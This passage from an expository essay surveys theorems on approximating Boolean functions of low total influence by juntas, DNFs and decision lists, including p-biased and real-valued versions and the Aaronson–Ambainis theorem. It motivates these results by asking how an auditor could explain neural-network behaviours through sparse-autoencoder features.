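For I = 2 and ε = ¼ in the table, the list can have up to 583,200 features, and each interaction involves at most four of them. A truth table on that many features would have about 10^175,561 rows, while there are about 4.8 × 10^21 possible terms, which carry at least half of the function's weight. In general, the list has length 2^O(I/ε) and each interaction involves O(I/ε) features, so the proof leaves 2^O(I²/ε²) terms. Biau makes the same comparison. The logarithm of the number of terms is quadratic in I/ε, while the logarithm of the truth table's size is exponential in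 I/ε.

Most of those terms must be negligible, because the squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most a million of them can be larger than one in a million. The number of terms worth keeping depends on how much of that total comes from very small coefficients.

### The Fourier entropy–influence conjecture

Entropy measures this spread. Treat the squared coefficients as probabilities and let

H(f) = Σ_S f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²).

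The majority of three voters has four terms of weight ¼ each, so its entropy is 2 bits. Its total influence is 1.5. A parity has a single term, so its entropy is 0 however many variables it involves. The function with 20 context features has 2^40 terms of equal weight, so its entropy is 40 bits. Its total influence is 11.

The 1996 conjecture of Friedgut and Kalai is that, for some constant C, every Boolean function f satisfies

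H(f) ≤ C · I(f).

A bound on the entropy H limits how many terms are needed to carry all but ε of the weight. H is the average of log₂(1/f̂(S)²) under these probabilities, so by Markov's inequality, the terms for which this logarithm exceeds H/ε have total weight at most ε. Every other term has weight at least 2^(-H/ε), so there are at most 2^(H/ε) of them. The conjecture would bound H by C · I, so 2^(C · I/ε) terms would be enough, instead of 2^O(I²/ε²).

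According to *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026), constructions by Hod show that C must exceed 6.45, even for monotone functions. With I = 2 and half the weight left out, C = 6.45 would give about 58 million terms, compared with 4.8 × 10^21 from Friedgut's proof. That is a great improvement, but 58 million interactions is still a long list. The exponential can't be removed altogether. For the function with 20 context features, capturing even half of the weight takes 550 billion terms, although one sentence was enough to define the function above, so the number of Fourier terms is sometimes a poor measure of how long a description needs to be.

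The conjecture was still open in general in November 2026. It is easy to show that H(f) is at most a constant times I(f) · log n, and recent work has replaced log n by smaller factors. Kelman and colleagues proved that H(f) is at most a constant times the weighted average of |S| log(|S| + 1), where the conjecture asks for the average of |S|. For a balanced function and a fixed error, they need only 2^O(I log I) terms, and removing the last logarithm would essentially settle the conjecture. Han proved another bound in 2025:

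H(f) ≤ C · (I(f) + Σ_i Inf_i(f) log(1/Inf_i(f))).

This bound is as good as the conjecture when most of the total influence comes from variables with high influence. For tribes, where every influence is about (ln n)/n, it is again weaker by a factor of log n. On the function with 20 context features, the two bounds are about 40 and 41, ignoring constants, compared with 220 for I(f) · log₂ n. The true entropy is 40.

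Kelman and colleagues deduce from these results that an algorithm that may choose its inputs can learn to predict a behaviour almost as well as the best function with total influence at most K. For a fixed accuracy, this takes time 2^O(K log K) multiplied by a power of n, and the behaviour itself need not have low total influence. The time is polynomial in n if K is at most of order log n/log log n, which is slightly below the order log n needed to cover ORs of polynomially many ANDs.

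### Classes for which the conjecture is proved

The largest recent advance is *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions* (Shmalo, October 2026), which proves that H(f) ≤ 8.937 · I(f) for every halfspace. Other researchers had claimed this result in an earlier report but withdrew it in a 2018 revision.

Shmalo's proof begins by making all the weights positive and ordering the features from heaviest to lightest. If feature i is inactive and pivotal, switching it on would reach the threshold. Switching on a heavier feature instead would also reach the threshold, and i would no longer be pivotal. So switching on heavier features never turns one pivotal setting of them into another. By Sperner's theorem, a collection of settings with this property contains at most a fraction 1/√(q+1) of all settings of q features. Redrawing some of the heavier features is therefore likely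 to stop i from being pivotal.

In Fourier terms, this means that a set containing i usually contains a sizeable share of the features heavier than i. Each member therefore tends to come soon after the previous one in the ordering, so we can identify the set with few bits per member. The average number of bits is at most a constant times the average set size, which equals the total influence.

The method extends to arbitrary Boolean combinations of m halfspaces, with a constant of 11.238 + 3.4 · log₂ m, or about 45 for m = 1,000. This covers any neural network with one hidden layer of m threshold units, whatever rule turns their states into a yes or no. But the theorem only bounds entropy relative to total influence and doesn't limit either one on its own. A majority vote of a million features has total influence 798, so the resulting bound on its number of terms is too large to be useful,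 even though a list of its weights is short and describes it exactly.

Other classes have needed different methods. In *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture*, González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026) fix one variable at a time, which leaves two functions, one for each value of the variable. The total influence of f is the average of the total influences of these two functions, plus the influence of the fixed variable. If we could always choose a variable for which the entropy of f exceeds the average entropy of the two functions by at most a constant times that variable's influence, the conjecture would follow by induction. González and colleagues found such variables for several new classes, including some tribes-like functions with overlapping blocks. They also found functions for which a stronger, sufficient inequality fails for some choices of the fixed variable.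 The conjecture remains unproved even for monotone functions.

Paraashar and Saurabh prove that the entropy H(f) is O(q) if a randomised procedure can compute f by checking at most q features, with error probability at most one third on every input. The procedure can choose each feature based on the values it has already seen. It may therefore check different features on different inputs, so the result applies to the function with 20 context features, for which q is 21. The bound suits an auditor who can explain each decision with a few features but needs different features for different decisions. It implies that 2^O(q/ε) interactions carry all but ε of the weight, though the features in those interactions may not form a short list.

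### What fewer terms are worth in data

Biau's estimator for monotone functions exploits the fact that there are fewer terms than truth-table entries. It fits one coefficient for each set of at most d selected features, and the fit is accurate only if the number of observations, N, is larger than the number of coefficients. The logarithm of the number of coefficients grows like d², so N observations allow a cut-off d of order √(log N). The terms above the cut-off have weight of order K/d, where K is the bound on total influence, which leads to the error of K/√(log N).

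An estimator that filled in the truth table would need at least one observation for each of the table's 2^|J| rows. Since |J| is exponential in d, the cut-off could only be of order log log N. With a trillion observations and K = 1, the constants in Biau's proof would allow interactions of at most four features if one counts terms, but only single features if one counts rows. Interactions of eight features would take roughly 10^60 observations.

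### A list for every behaviour

The analysis so far covers only one output, but a network has many behaviours that might concern an auditor, and each has its own list. The union of these lists can be long even if each list is short. In the extreme case, a network has a million features and a million behaviours, and the i-th behaviour occurs exactly when feature i is active. Each behaviour then has total influence 1 and a list of length one, but the union contains every feature.

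In less extreme cases, the size of the union depends on how much the lists overlap. If 50,000 behaviours each depend on 20 features chosen independently at random from a million, the union contains about 632,000 features. With 150,000 behaviours, it contains about 95% of the million. If all the behaviours depend on the same 20 features, the union contains only those 20. Friedgut's theorem applies to one output at a time, so it doesn't determine the overlap, which an auditor would have to measure.

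Errors also add up across behaviours. If an auditor wants the predictions for 1,000 behaviours to be right simultaneously on 99% of inputs, this is guaranteed only if each prediction is wrong on at most one input in 100,000. For a behaviour with total influence 1, I/ε is then 100,000, and the theorem's bound on the list's length is exponential in that number.

One could instead ask a single question, such as whether any of the harmful behaviours occurs. The answer is one Boolean function, the OR of the separate ones, and its total influence is at most the sum of theirs. But it may have no short list even if each of its parts is trivial. For example, the large tribes function is the OR of 58,823 behaviours, each of which occurs when all 17 features in one block are active. Each behaviour occurs on one input in 131,072, so predicting "never" requires an empty list and is wrong on less than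 0.001% of inputs. Combining these predictions again gives the constant guess, which is wrong on 36% of inputs.

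## What replaces a junta when features are rarely active?

If features were fair coin flips, about 500,000 out of a million would be active on each input. Sparse autoencoders are instead trained to keep only a small fraction of their features active at a time. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early replication, about 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 (a token is a word or part of a word). That figure may exaggerate how rare real features are, because these very rare features all turned out to be the same one, and only 7% of the features in one of Anthropic's own autoencoders were as rare. Other features are common, with a substantial fraction active on 10% to 50% of tokens, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025).

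The simplest model of rare features is the p-biased measure, under which each of the n variables is independently active with probability p. In this section, 1 means active or "yes" and 0 means inactive or "no". A variable's influence means its resampling influence, 2p(1-p) times the probability that the variable is pivotal. Friedgut's junta theorem still holds for any fixed p, but its bound on the length of the list grows without limit as p approaches 0.

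### One active feature out of a thousand

Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever at least one of 1,000 features is active, and each is independently active on one input in 1,000. The behaviour then occurs on 1 - 0.999^1,000, or 63%, of inputs. A feature is pivotal when the other 999 are all inactive, which has probability 0.368. Its influence is therefore 2 · 0.001 · 0.999 · 0.368, or 0.000735, and the total influence of all 1,000 features is 0.74. If each feature is instead active with some other small probability p, the OR of 1/p features has about the same total influence, because the total is 2(1-p)^(1/p), which is close to 2/e.

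No short list of features predicts this behaviour. Suppose an auditor reads 20 of the features. All 20 are inactive on 98% of inputs, and the behaviour still occurs on 62% of those. The best guess is "yes" whatever the 20 features show, and it is wrong on 37% of all inputs, the same error rate as with no list. Reading more features doesn't reduce the error until the list has 308, and an error of 10% requires 760. With a million features, each active on one input in a million, the total influence is again 0.74, and an error of 10% requires a list of about 760,000. Hatami's *A Structure Theorem for Boolean Functions with Small Total Influences* (2010) uses this function to show why the earlier theorems help little for small p.

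Yet each "yes" is easy to explain, because one active feature certifies it whatever the values of the other 999. The certifying feature differs from input to input, though.

Friedgut's proof fails here because it relies on variables with little influence being rarely pivotal, which is true for fair bits. In the OR example, each feature is pivotal on 37% of inputs, and its influence is tiny only because redrawing a rare feature seldom changes its value.

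Hypercontractivity also becomes much weaker. *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the function x₁, which is 1 when the first feature is active. Its 2-norm is p^(1/2), but after noise with parameter ρ its 4-norm is still at least ρ · p^(1/4). For the noise to bring the 4-norm below the original 2-norm, ρ can be at most p^(1/4). If p is one in a million, this limit is 0.03, compared with 0.58 for fair bits. Since noise multiplies a term in d variables by ρ^d, noise this strong removes nearly everything the proof needs to measure.

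### Random graphs and Friedgut's conjecture

Much of the work on rare variables comes from the study of random graphs. A random graph joins each pair of vertices by an edge independently with probability p, so every possible edge is a p-biased variable. A graph with 1,415 vertices has 1,000,405 possible edges and 471 million possible triangles. If p is 1/880, each triangle is present with probability about 1.5 in a billion, and the graph contains at least one triangle about half the time.

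To find the total influence of this property, we can use a formula that Margulis and Russo discovered. For a monotone function f,

I_p(f) = 2p(1-p) · (d/dp) Pr[f = 1],

where I_p(f) is the total influence at bias p. For triangles this gives about 2.1. The formula also gives low total influence a concrete meaning, which is that the property becomes more common only gradually as p rises. If we raise the edge probability by 10%, the chance of a triangle rises from 50% to about 60%. Graph theorists call such a threshold coarse. At a sharp threshold, the chance goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while p changes by a much smaller percentage.

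Friedgut (1999), in *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem*, proved that every monotone graph property with low total influence resembles the triangle property. There is a list of small graphs, of bounded size, such that having the property is nearly always equivalent to containing one of them. One consequence is that a threshold can be coarse only if the critical edge probability is a rational power of the number of vertices. (For triangles, the power is -1.)

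The proof depends on symmetry. Relabelling the vertices doesn't affect a graph property, so all triangles play the same role, whereas a network's features have no such symmetry. Friedgut conjectured that, even without symmetry, every monotone function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a monotone DNF whose width depends only on K and ε, not on n or p. A DNF is an OR of ANDs, and its width is the largest number of variables in any of its ANDs. A monotone DNF never requires a variable to be inactive. The OR of 1,000 features has width 1, and the triangle property has width 3.

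### Boosters

Bourgain proved a weaker statement without assuming symmetry, in an appendix to Friedgut's paper. If a monotone behaviour has total influence at most K, and its probability isn't close to 0 or 1, then some set of O(K) features is a booster, meaning that the behaviour becomes noticeably more likely when all of them are active. Bourgain guaranteed an increase of e^(-O(K²)). Keevash and colleagues improved this to e^(-O(K)), which is the best possible.

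In the random graph, adding one edge raises the chance of a triangle by only about 0.1 percentage points, but adding all three edges of a triangle raises it from 50% to 100%. Testing features one at a time would therefore miss this joint effect.

Hatami showed that activating some larger set of features, still of bounded size, raises the probability of the behaviour as close to 1 as we like. But such a booster may explain very little of the behaviour. For example, any particular triangle is present in only one graph in 680 million, so finding one triangle explains almost none of the cases in which the behaviour occurs.

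Functions that aren't monotone may have no boosters. In Hatami's example, each of n features is active with probability 1/n, and the behaviour occurs when an even number of them are active. Its total influence is just under 2, and it occurs on 57% of inputs. If we fix any 20 of a million features to any values, the probability that the behaviour occurs is still about 57% or 43%.

### Letting the relevant features depend on the input

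Hatami's main theorem also covers this last function. It uses a collection of tests. Each test reads a particular set of features and, if the result is positive, reveals all of them. A function is a k-pseudo-junta if the tests reveal at most k features on average and the function's output depends only on which features they reveal and the values of those features.

An ordinary junta needs only one test, which reads the listed features and is always positive. For the 1,000 rare features, we can give each feature its own test, which is positive when the feature is active. If only features 17 and 402 are active, the tests reveal exactly those two, so we know that at least one feature is active and that the number of active features is even. If the tests reveal nothing, we know that no feature is active, which also determines the values of the OR and the even-number function. The tests reveal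 one feature on average, so both functions are 1-pseudo-juntas.

Hatami proved that every function with total influence I is ε-close to a k-pseudo-junta with

k = exp(10^10 · ⌈I⌉² / ε²),

where ⌈I⌉ is I rounded up. The size of k doesn't depend on n or p, and a version with a larger bound applies to independent variables of any kind. In the other direction, every k-pseudo-junta has total influence at most 2k. Redrawing a feature can change the output only if the tests reveal that feature before or after the change, and each of these has the same probability.

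A pseudo-junta is less useful to an auditor than the small k in these examples might suggest. The auditor has to run all 1,000 tests to learn that they reveal nothing. Also, the pseudo-junta that approximates a monotone f may not itself be monotone. Switching on another feature could then change a "yes" to a "no", so the revealed features might not certify the output. Hatami left open this remaining gap in Friedgut's conjecture.

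### From pseudo-juntas to certificates

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, closed the gap in September. They proved that for p ≤ ½, every monotone function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a monotone DNF of width

exp(O((K + 1)² / ε²)).

The first step is to make Hatami's approximation monotone without making it less accurate. The procedure takes the features one at a time. With the values of all features except feature i fixed, the approximation violates monotonicity if it is 1 when feature i is inactive and 0 when feature i is active. The procedure repairs this by changing both values to 1 with probability 1-p, or both to 0 with probability p. One random choice applies to all the violations for feature i.

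To see why this works, suppose the true function is 0 whether or not feature i is active. Before the repair, the approximation was wrong when the feature was inactive, which has probability 1-p. Afterwards it is wrong only if the repair set both values to 1, which also has probability 1-p. If the true function is 1 in both cases, the error is p before and after. Otherwise, because the true function is monotone, it must be 0 when the feature is inactive and 1 when it is active. The approximation was then wrong in both cases, so the repair can only reduce the error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the random choice.

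Changing both values to 0 requires knowing what the approximation would be if feature i were active. Liu and Meng therefore run the tests as though every feature for which they chose 0 were active, which raises the effective activation rate from p to 2p - p². If no test reads more than d features, their bound on the average number of revealed features grows by a factor of at most 2^d.

If the monotone approximation is 1 at an input, it stays 1 when every feature that the tests did not reveal is switched off. The positive tests stay positive because their own features haven't changed, and switching features off can't make any other test positive. Since the approximation is monotone, it is 1 at every input where the revealed active features are active, so those features form a certificate. Each certificate gives an AND, and the DNF is the OR of all the ANDs that are not too wide. By Markov's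 inequality, few inputs have a certificate above the width limit.

With help from GPT-6 Astra, Liu and Meng also produced a version of the whole proof that the proof checker Lean has verified.

### Decision lists and the optimal width

In November 2026, Yuval Filmus and Dor Minzer gave a simpler proof in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*. Their proof reduces the width to 2^(O(K/ε)) and extends the theorem to non-monotone functions. The example of 2^K blocks in the previous section shows that this width is optimal. Filmus and Minzer had asked ChatGPT 6 to apply the work of Keevash and colleagues. It failed at first, but found the improved bound after they encouraged it. They then guessed the general theorem, which ChatGPT confirmed, and rewrote the proofs for human readers.

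The general theorem uses positive decision lists. Each rule in a list names a set of features and an output, and it applies when all of those features are active. The first rule that applies determines the output. If no rule applies, the list returns a default output. The list's width is the largest number of features in any rule. A monotone DNF is the special case in which every rule returns "yes" and the default is "no".

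Ordering the rules lets the list handle behaviours like the even-number function. For 1,000 features, the list starts with a rule for every set of three features, each with the output "no". Next come rules for every pair, with the output "yes", and then for every single feature, with the output "no". The default is "yes". If exactly two features are active, no rule for three features applies, and the rule for that pair gives the right answer. The list is wrong only when the number of active features is even and at least four, which happens on 1.6% of inputs. Without an order, a rule for "exactly these two features are active" would have to mention the 998 inactive ones.

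Filmus and Minzer proved that every function with total influence at most K is ε-close to a positive decision list of width 2^(O(K/ε)). If the function is monotone, it is ε-close to a monotone DNF of that width.

Conversely, a positive decision list of width w has total influence at most 2w. If the first rule that applies to an input doesn't mention an active feature, switching that feature off doesn't change the output, because the rule still applies and no earlier rule can start to apply. At most w active features are therefore pivotal at any input. Total influence is 2(1-p) times the average number of active pivotal features, which gives the bound.

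### The proof in four steps

The proof uses a version of the Fourier expansion for rare variables. Instead of x_i, the products contain

(x_i - p) / √(p(1-p)),

which has average 0 and average square 1. Parseval's identity holds as before, and total influence is 2 Σ |S| f̂(S)². The first step, as for fair bits, is to drop all terms with more than d = K/ε variables, which have total weight at most ε/2.

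The second step removes terms with too little influence. For fair bits, Friedgut could drop every term that contains a weak variable. This fails for the random graph, where every edge is weak but the three edges of a triangle are together decisive. Filmus and Minzer therefore measure the influence of sets of features. For a set T, they start with the change in f when the first feature in T is switched on, then take the change in that change when the second is switched on, and so on. The influence of T is the average square of the final result. For a single feature, this is the probability that the feature is pivotal. In the random graph, it is about 0.0009 for one edge and about ½ for the three edges of a triangle.

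A set is an influential coalition if its influence, computed from the terms that remain after the first step, is at least η = 2^(-20d). The proof keeps a term only if its set of variables is a union of influential coalitions. Every dropped term then has some variable i that belongs to no influential coalition within that term. Group the dropped terms according to this variable and remove the factor for i from each. The function that results for each i is global, meaning that no set of variables has much influence on it. Keevash and colleagues had proved that hypercontractivity works for global functions with an amount of noise that doesn't depend on p. (The troublesome function x₁ isn't global, because the first feature determines it.) The rest of the calculation resembles Friedgut's. Adding up over i brings in the total influence, and the dropped terms have total weight at most

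½ · 5^d · η^(1/4) · K,

which the choice of η makes smaller than ε.

For fair bits, the proof could essentially stop here, because only a bounded number of variables would remain. When features are rare, there may still be very many influential coalitions, such as the 471 million triangles, but very few of them are fully active at once. The random graph contains 0.69 triangles on average, and in general the average number of fully active coalitions is at most 2^(O(d))/η, whatever n and p are.

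The third step uses this to replace the Fourier terms with ANDs. An AND is zero whenever one of its conditions fails, but a Fourier term is non-zero at every input, because its factor for an inactive feature is about -√p instead of 0. The conversion draws a second random input y and replaces p with y_i in the numerator of each factor. Since y_i is p on average, the new product equals the old one on average. For a given y, the product of the factors x_i - y_i is non-zero only if x and y differ on every variable in the term, so it is a multiple of the AND that requires a feature to be active where y_i is 0 and inactive where y_i is 1. Averaging over 2^d/ε draws of y reduces the mean squared error of this replacement to at most ε. Since each remaining term is a union of influential coalitions, its AND is a product of ANDs on those coalitions.

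The approximation at an input depends only on which ANDs have all their required active features active, and on the values of the other features those ANDs mention. To build the decision list, Filmus and Minzer write a rule for every possible combination of these ANDs and values. Each rule requires the active features in its combination and returns the approximation, rounded to 0 or 1. Rules for combinations with more ANDs come first, and among combinations with equally many ANDs, rules that require more active features come first. If a rule for the wrong combination applies to an input, it comes after the correct rule, so it doesn't change the output. Filmus and Minzer then delete the rules for combinations of more than 2^(O(K/ε)) ANDs. By Markov's inequality, few inputs need these rules. Each AND has at most d variables, so the remaining rules have the required width.

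For a monotone function, an extra step similar to Liu and Meng's makes the approximation monotone, and the order of the rules no longer matters.

The constants in these proofs are far too large for practical use. For K = 1 and an error of 10%, the bound on the width from Liu and Meng's proof has about seven trillion digits. The bound from Filmus and Minzer's proof of the general theorem is about 10^4,232. Neither bound is informative for a network with a million features, because both exceed a million, and a decision list whose rules can use every feature can compute any function exactly. The theorems show what kind of description to look for, but an auditor would have to determine by experiment how wide the rules need to be.

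### Bourgain's theorem for rare features

Filmus and Minzer also prove a p-biased version of Bourgain's theorem, whose original version for fair bits required only a small Fourier tail. If the Fourier weight of f on sets of at least k variables is at most ε/√k under the p-biased measure, then f is O(ε)-close to a positive decision list of width 2^(O(k))/ε^(O(1)). If f is also monotone, it is O(ε)-close to a monotone DNF of that width.

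The first, third and fourth steps need little change, but the second relied on total influence, which may now be large. The proof therefore draws the input in two stages. The first stage fixes each feature as inactive with probability 1-2p, and the second sets each remaining feature by a fair coin flip. A feature is then active with probability 2p · ½ = p, as required. After the first stage, what remains is a function of fair bits, so Bourgain's original theorem applies.

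In the OR example, the first stage leaves about two of the 1,000 features undecided, so the remaining function is the OR of about two fair bits. In the random graph, about 2,300 edges remain undecided, but they form only 5.5 triangles on average, so only about 17 edges can still matter. In both cases the remaining function is a small junta, but the variables it depends on change with the outcome of the first stage. A small junta has bounded total influence, so the second step's argument applies. Filmus and Minzer then average over the first stage and show that replacing each remaining function with its junta causes only a small error.

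### Short rules, but many of them

Each rule in these descriptions involves a bounded number of features, but the number of rules cannot be bounded independently of n and p. A DNF with N rules of width w contains at most N · w features, and predicting the OR of 1,000 features with 10% error requires reading 760 of them. At a fixed width, the number of rules must therefore grow in proportion to 1/p. The triangle property needs only three features per rule but has 471 million rules when written out in full. The decision list for the even-number function has 167 million rules for only 1,000 features.

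For fair bits, one theorem does limit the number of rules. In *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, Keller and Lifshitz (2017) consider a behaviour of probability μ whose total influence is close to the minimum for that probability, at most 2μ(log₂(1/μ) + M). They show that some DNF with 2^(2^(O(M/ε))) rules is wrong on at most a fraction εμ of inputs. Because this error is relative to μ, the guarantee remains meaningful for rare behaviours. But the number of rules is doubly exponential in M, and they prove that this can't be avoided.

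When features are rarely active, an auditor can hope for short explanations of individual outputs. If a monotone DNF describes the behaviour, a few active features can explain any "yes", but not a "no", which depends on every rule failing. In a general decision list, even a "yes" may depend on earlier rules failing. In the even-number example, two active features give a "yes" only if no third feature is active.

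Finding the rules may be even harder. Liu and Meng leave open how many ANDs are necessary and how much computation it takes to find them. Sampling ordinary inputs would be impractical for the triangle property, because an auditor would have to sample about 680 million inputs on average before a given rule applied once.

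## Do the theorems hold when features and outputs are real numbers?

A sparse autoencoder assigns a strength to each active feature, and a language model outputs probabilities. To use the theorems above, an auditor has to round each of these numbers to one of two values. Some theorems apply to real numbers directly, but they need stronger assumptions, and the most recent one gives a different short list of features for each input instead of one list for all inputs.

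We first let the outputs be real numbers and keep the features as independent fair bits with values 1 and -1. For a real-valued function f, the influence of variable i is the average of (D_i f)², where D_i f is half the change in the output when x_i changes from -1 to 1. The Fourier formulas for influence and total influence still hold. A junta g approximates f with error ε if the average of (f - g)² is at most ε.

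### Scores made of many small contributions

The earlier counterexample, (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n, has degree 1 and total influence 1, yet any k variables account for only k/n of its variance. However, it can be as large as √n, which is 1,000 for a million features, so it may not apply to bounded outputs such as probabilities or scores on a fixed scale.

Bounding the function doesn't help. We can bound it by dividing it by 3, then clipping values above 1 to 1 and values below -1 to -1. With a million features, the clipping changes the value on only 0.3% of inputs. Flipping one feature changes the clipped sum by at most 2/(3√n), so each influence is at most 1/(9n), and the total influence is about 0.111. The variance is also about 0.111, so the total influence is almost as low as the Poincaré inequality allows. But the function treats all features alike, so a list of k features still explains at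 most k/n of the variance. An auditor who listed half a million features would leave at least half of the variance unexplained.

The KKL proof fails for the clipped sum at the same step as for the original sum. That step requires the squared 4/3-norm of D_i f to be at most Inf_i(f)^{3/2}, which here is 3.7 × 10^-11. But D_i f equals 0.00033 on 99.7% of inputs, so its squared 4/3-norm is 1.1 × 10^-7, about the same as the influence.

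We could instead add up the averages of |D_i f|, without squaring. For two-valued outputs this total absolute influence is the same as total influence, but for the clipped sum it is 332 instead of 0.111. If we choose a threshold at random between -1 and 1 and output "yes" when f exceeds it, the total absolute influence of f is the average total influence of the resulting yes-or-no functions. For the clipped sum, a threshold of 0 gives the majority function, whose total influence is 798. So an auditor who finds that a score has low squared total influence can't apply Friedgut's theorem to decisions based on that score.

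Friedgut's theorem extends to f if the total absolute influence is at most L. We threshold f at about 1/ε evenly spaced values and apply the theorem to each resulting Boolean function, allowing more error for those with higher total influence. The average of the resulting juntas approximates f with mean absolute error O(ε), and together the juntas use at most (1/ε) · 2^{O(L/ε)} variables.

### How small the tail must be

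Bourgain's theorem for two-valued functions requires the weight on sets of at least k variables to be below a small multiple of 1/√k. This condition is not enough for bounded functions. For example, let f(x) be the average outcome of a majority vote after each vote has been replaced, with probability ½, by a new coin flip. With many voters, f is a smooth S-shaped function of the vote margin, much like the output of a logistic classifier. The noise divides the weight on sets of size j by 4^j, so the weight on sets of more than five voters drops from 0.21 for majority to less than 0.000002 for f. Yet f depends on all voters equally, so no function of only a few voters approximates it.

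Dinur and colleagues found how small the tail has to be. If f has values between -1 and 1, and its weight on sets of more than k variables is at most

exp(-C · k² · log k / ε)

for a suitable constant C, then some junta on 2^{O(k)}/ε² variables approximates f with error ε. Suppose k = 10 and ε = 0.1, and set the unspecified constants to 1. Bourgain's theorem then allows a tail of about 3%, while this one allows only 10^-1000, which nobody could check by sampling.

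The proof drops all terms with more than k variables, which leaves a polynomial g of degree k. The total influence of g is at most k, so only 2^{O(k)}/ε² variables can have influence above the proof's threshold. Suppose the other variables still contributed a noticeable amount. In the simplest case, their contribution is a sum of many small independent terms with total variance ε. Such a sum is close to Gaussian, so its size exceeds 2 with probability around exp(-2/ε). But f never exceeds 1 in size, so f and g would differ by at least 1 on those inputs. The average of (f - g)² is the weight that the proof dropped, and the theorem assumes this weight is too small for such a difference.

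Higher-order terms of g could cancel the sum just where it is large. To rule this out, Dinur and colleagues average g over noisy copies of an input x. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the noise parameter ρ, and its linear coefficient is the value at x of the part of g without interactions. If that coefficient is a, a property of Chebyshev polynomials implies that the polynomial has size at least |a|/(2k + 2) at one of a few fixed values of ρ, so the cancellation can't happen at every noise level. This argument requires the sum to be about k times larger than before, which happens only with probability exp(-O(k²)) when ε is fixed. A further step, which fixes variables at random to turn interactions into single-variable terms, adds the factor log k.

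O'Donnell and Zhao (2018), in *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications*, removed the log k, but their list can have 2^{O(k²/ε)} variables. The k² in the required bound on the weight on sets of more than k variables cannot be removed. Dinur and colleagues show this by applying a Chebyshev polynomial of degree k to (x₁ + … + x_n)/(10k√n) and setting the result to 0 wherever its absolute value exceeds 1. This function's weight on sets of more than k variables is only exp(-Ω(k²)), but no function of only half the variables approximates it well.

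A function of degree at most d has no weight above level d, so it meets the condition. If its values are bounded, it is close to a junta on 2^{O(d)}/ε² variables. The list has to be exponentially long in d even for two-valued outputs. In the earlier example, 20 context features select one of 1,048,576 content features. That function has degree 21, and any list with 10% error must include at least 80% of the content features.

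### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

If the full list has to be so long, we might look for a single influential variable to read first. The junta theorem of Dinur and colleagues guarantees one, but its lower bound on that variable's influence is exponentially small in d. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some variable has influence at least a power of Var(f)/d, whatever the number of variables. They were motivated by quantum computing, where the probability that an algorithm answers "yes" after T queries to its input is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits.

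For degree 1, the proof takes two lines. Let f = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n have values between -1 and 1. Choosing every x_i to agree in sign with a_i, and then every x_i to disagree, shows that the |a_i| add up to at most 1. The variance is the sum of the a_i², so it is at most the largest |a_i|, and some variable therefore has influence at least Var(f)². This result doesn't cover the sum (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n, which is unbounded, or its clipped copy, because clipping creates high-order interactions. A polynomial of degree d with values between -1 and 1 has total absolute influence at most d², so the clipped sum, whose total absolute influence is 332, has degree at least 19.

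O'Donnell and Zhao extend the argument to polynomials of the form y₁g₁(z) + … + y_n g_n(z), in which every term contains exactly one of the variables y_i. For any fixed z, the same choice of signs shows that the |g_i(z)| add up to at most 1. But the influence of y_i is the average of g_i², and going from averages of |g_i| to averages of squares can lose a factor exponential in the degree. They therefore show that some variable has influence at least e^{2-2d} · Var(f)². They also prove that settling the conjecture for polynomials of this form would settle it in general, but they do not remove the exponential loss.

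Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved it in November 2026. Every function of degree at most d with values between -1 and 1 has a variable i with

Inf_i(f) ≥ 0.00008 · Var(f)^{5/2} / d^6.

The result also holds for values between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, with a different constant. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, running in a research system built at a startup, found the proof. According to Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof checker Lean has verified it.

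The guaranteed influence is small. If Var(f) = 1, the largest possible value, a function of degree 10 must have a variable with influence at least 8 × 10^-11. With a million features, simple averaging guarantees a variable with influence at least 10^-6, and the theorem improves on that only for degrees 1 and 2. The theorem's advantage is that its bound does not depend on the number of features.

For two-valued outputs, such a result had been known since 2005, when Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio proved that if a procedure can compute f by reading at most D variables one after another, then some variable has influence at least Var(f)/D. A two-valued function of degree d can always be computed with D no larger than a fixed power of d. Real-valued functions have no such limit, since the average of n features has degree 1 but computing it exactly requires reading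 all n.

### Putting a price on each feature

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter account of the proof, with weaker exponents. Its main tool is the fractional certificate, which assigns each feature a weight at a given input x. The weights must be large enough that changing any set of features alters the output by at most the sum of their weights. For the average of n features with values 0 and 1, a weight of 1/n for each is enough, so the certificate's total weight is 1 even though no small set of features fixes the average.

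If p is a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1, every input has a certificate of total weight O(d²). The d² comes from Markov's inequality on derivatives of polynomials. Suppose several non-overlapping groups of features each raise the output when flipped alone, and each group is flipped independently with probability t. The average output is then a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and it stays between 0 and 1. Its slope at t = 0 is the sum of the increases that the groups produce separately, and Markov's inequality bounds this slope by d². A version of this bound for overlapping groups gives the certificate's weights by linear-programming duality. The rest of the proof doesn't use the degree.

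The central inequality is about a yes-or-no function f. Write c(x) for the cost of a certificate at x. Then some variable has influence at least

4 · E[1/c(x), counting only "yes" inputs] · E[1/c(x), counting only "no" inputs].

For f = x₁, all costs are 1 and the bound is 4 · ½ · ½ = 1, which is the exact influence. In the tribes function with 1,024 blocks of 10 features, a fully active block certifies a "yes" at a cost of 10. Certifying a "no" takes one inactive feature from every block, at a cost of 1,024. The inequality guarantees an influence of at least 0.00009, and the true value is 0.00072. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had conjectured a bound that depends only on the costs at "yes" inputs. The tribes function is a counterexample, because those costs are small and all the influences are tiny.

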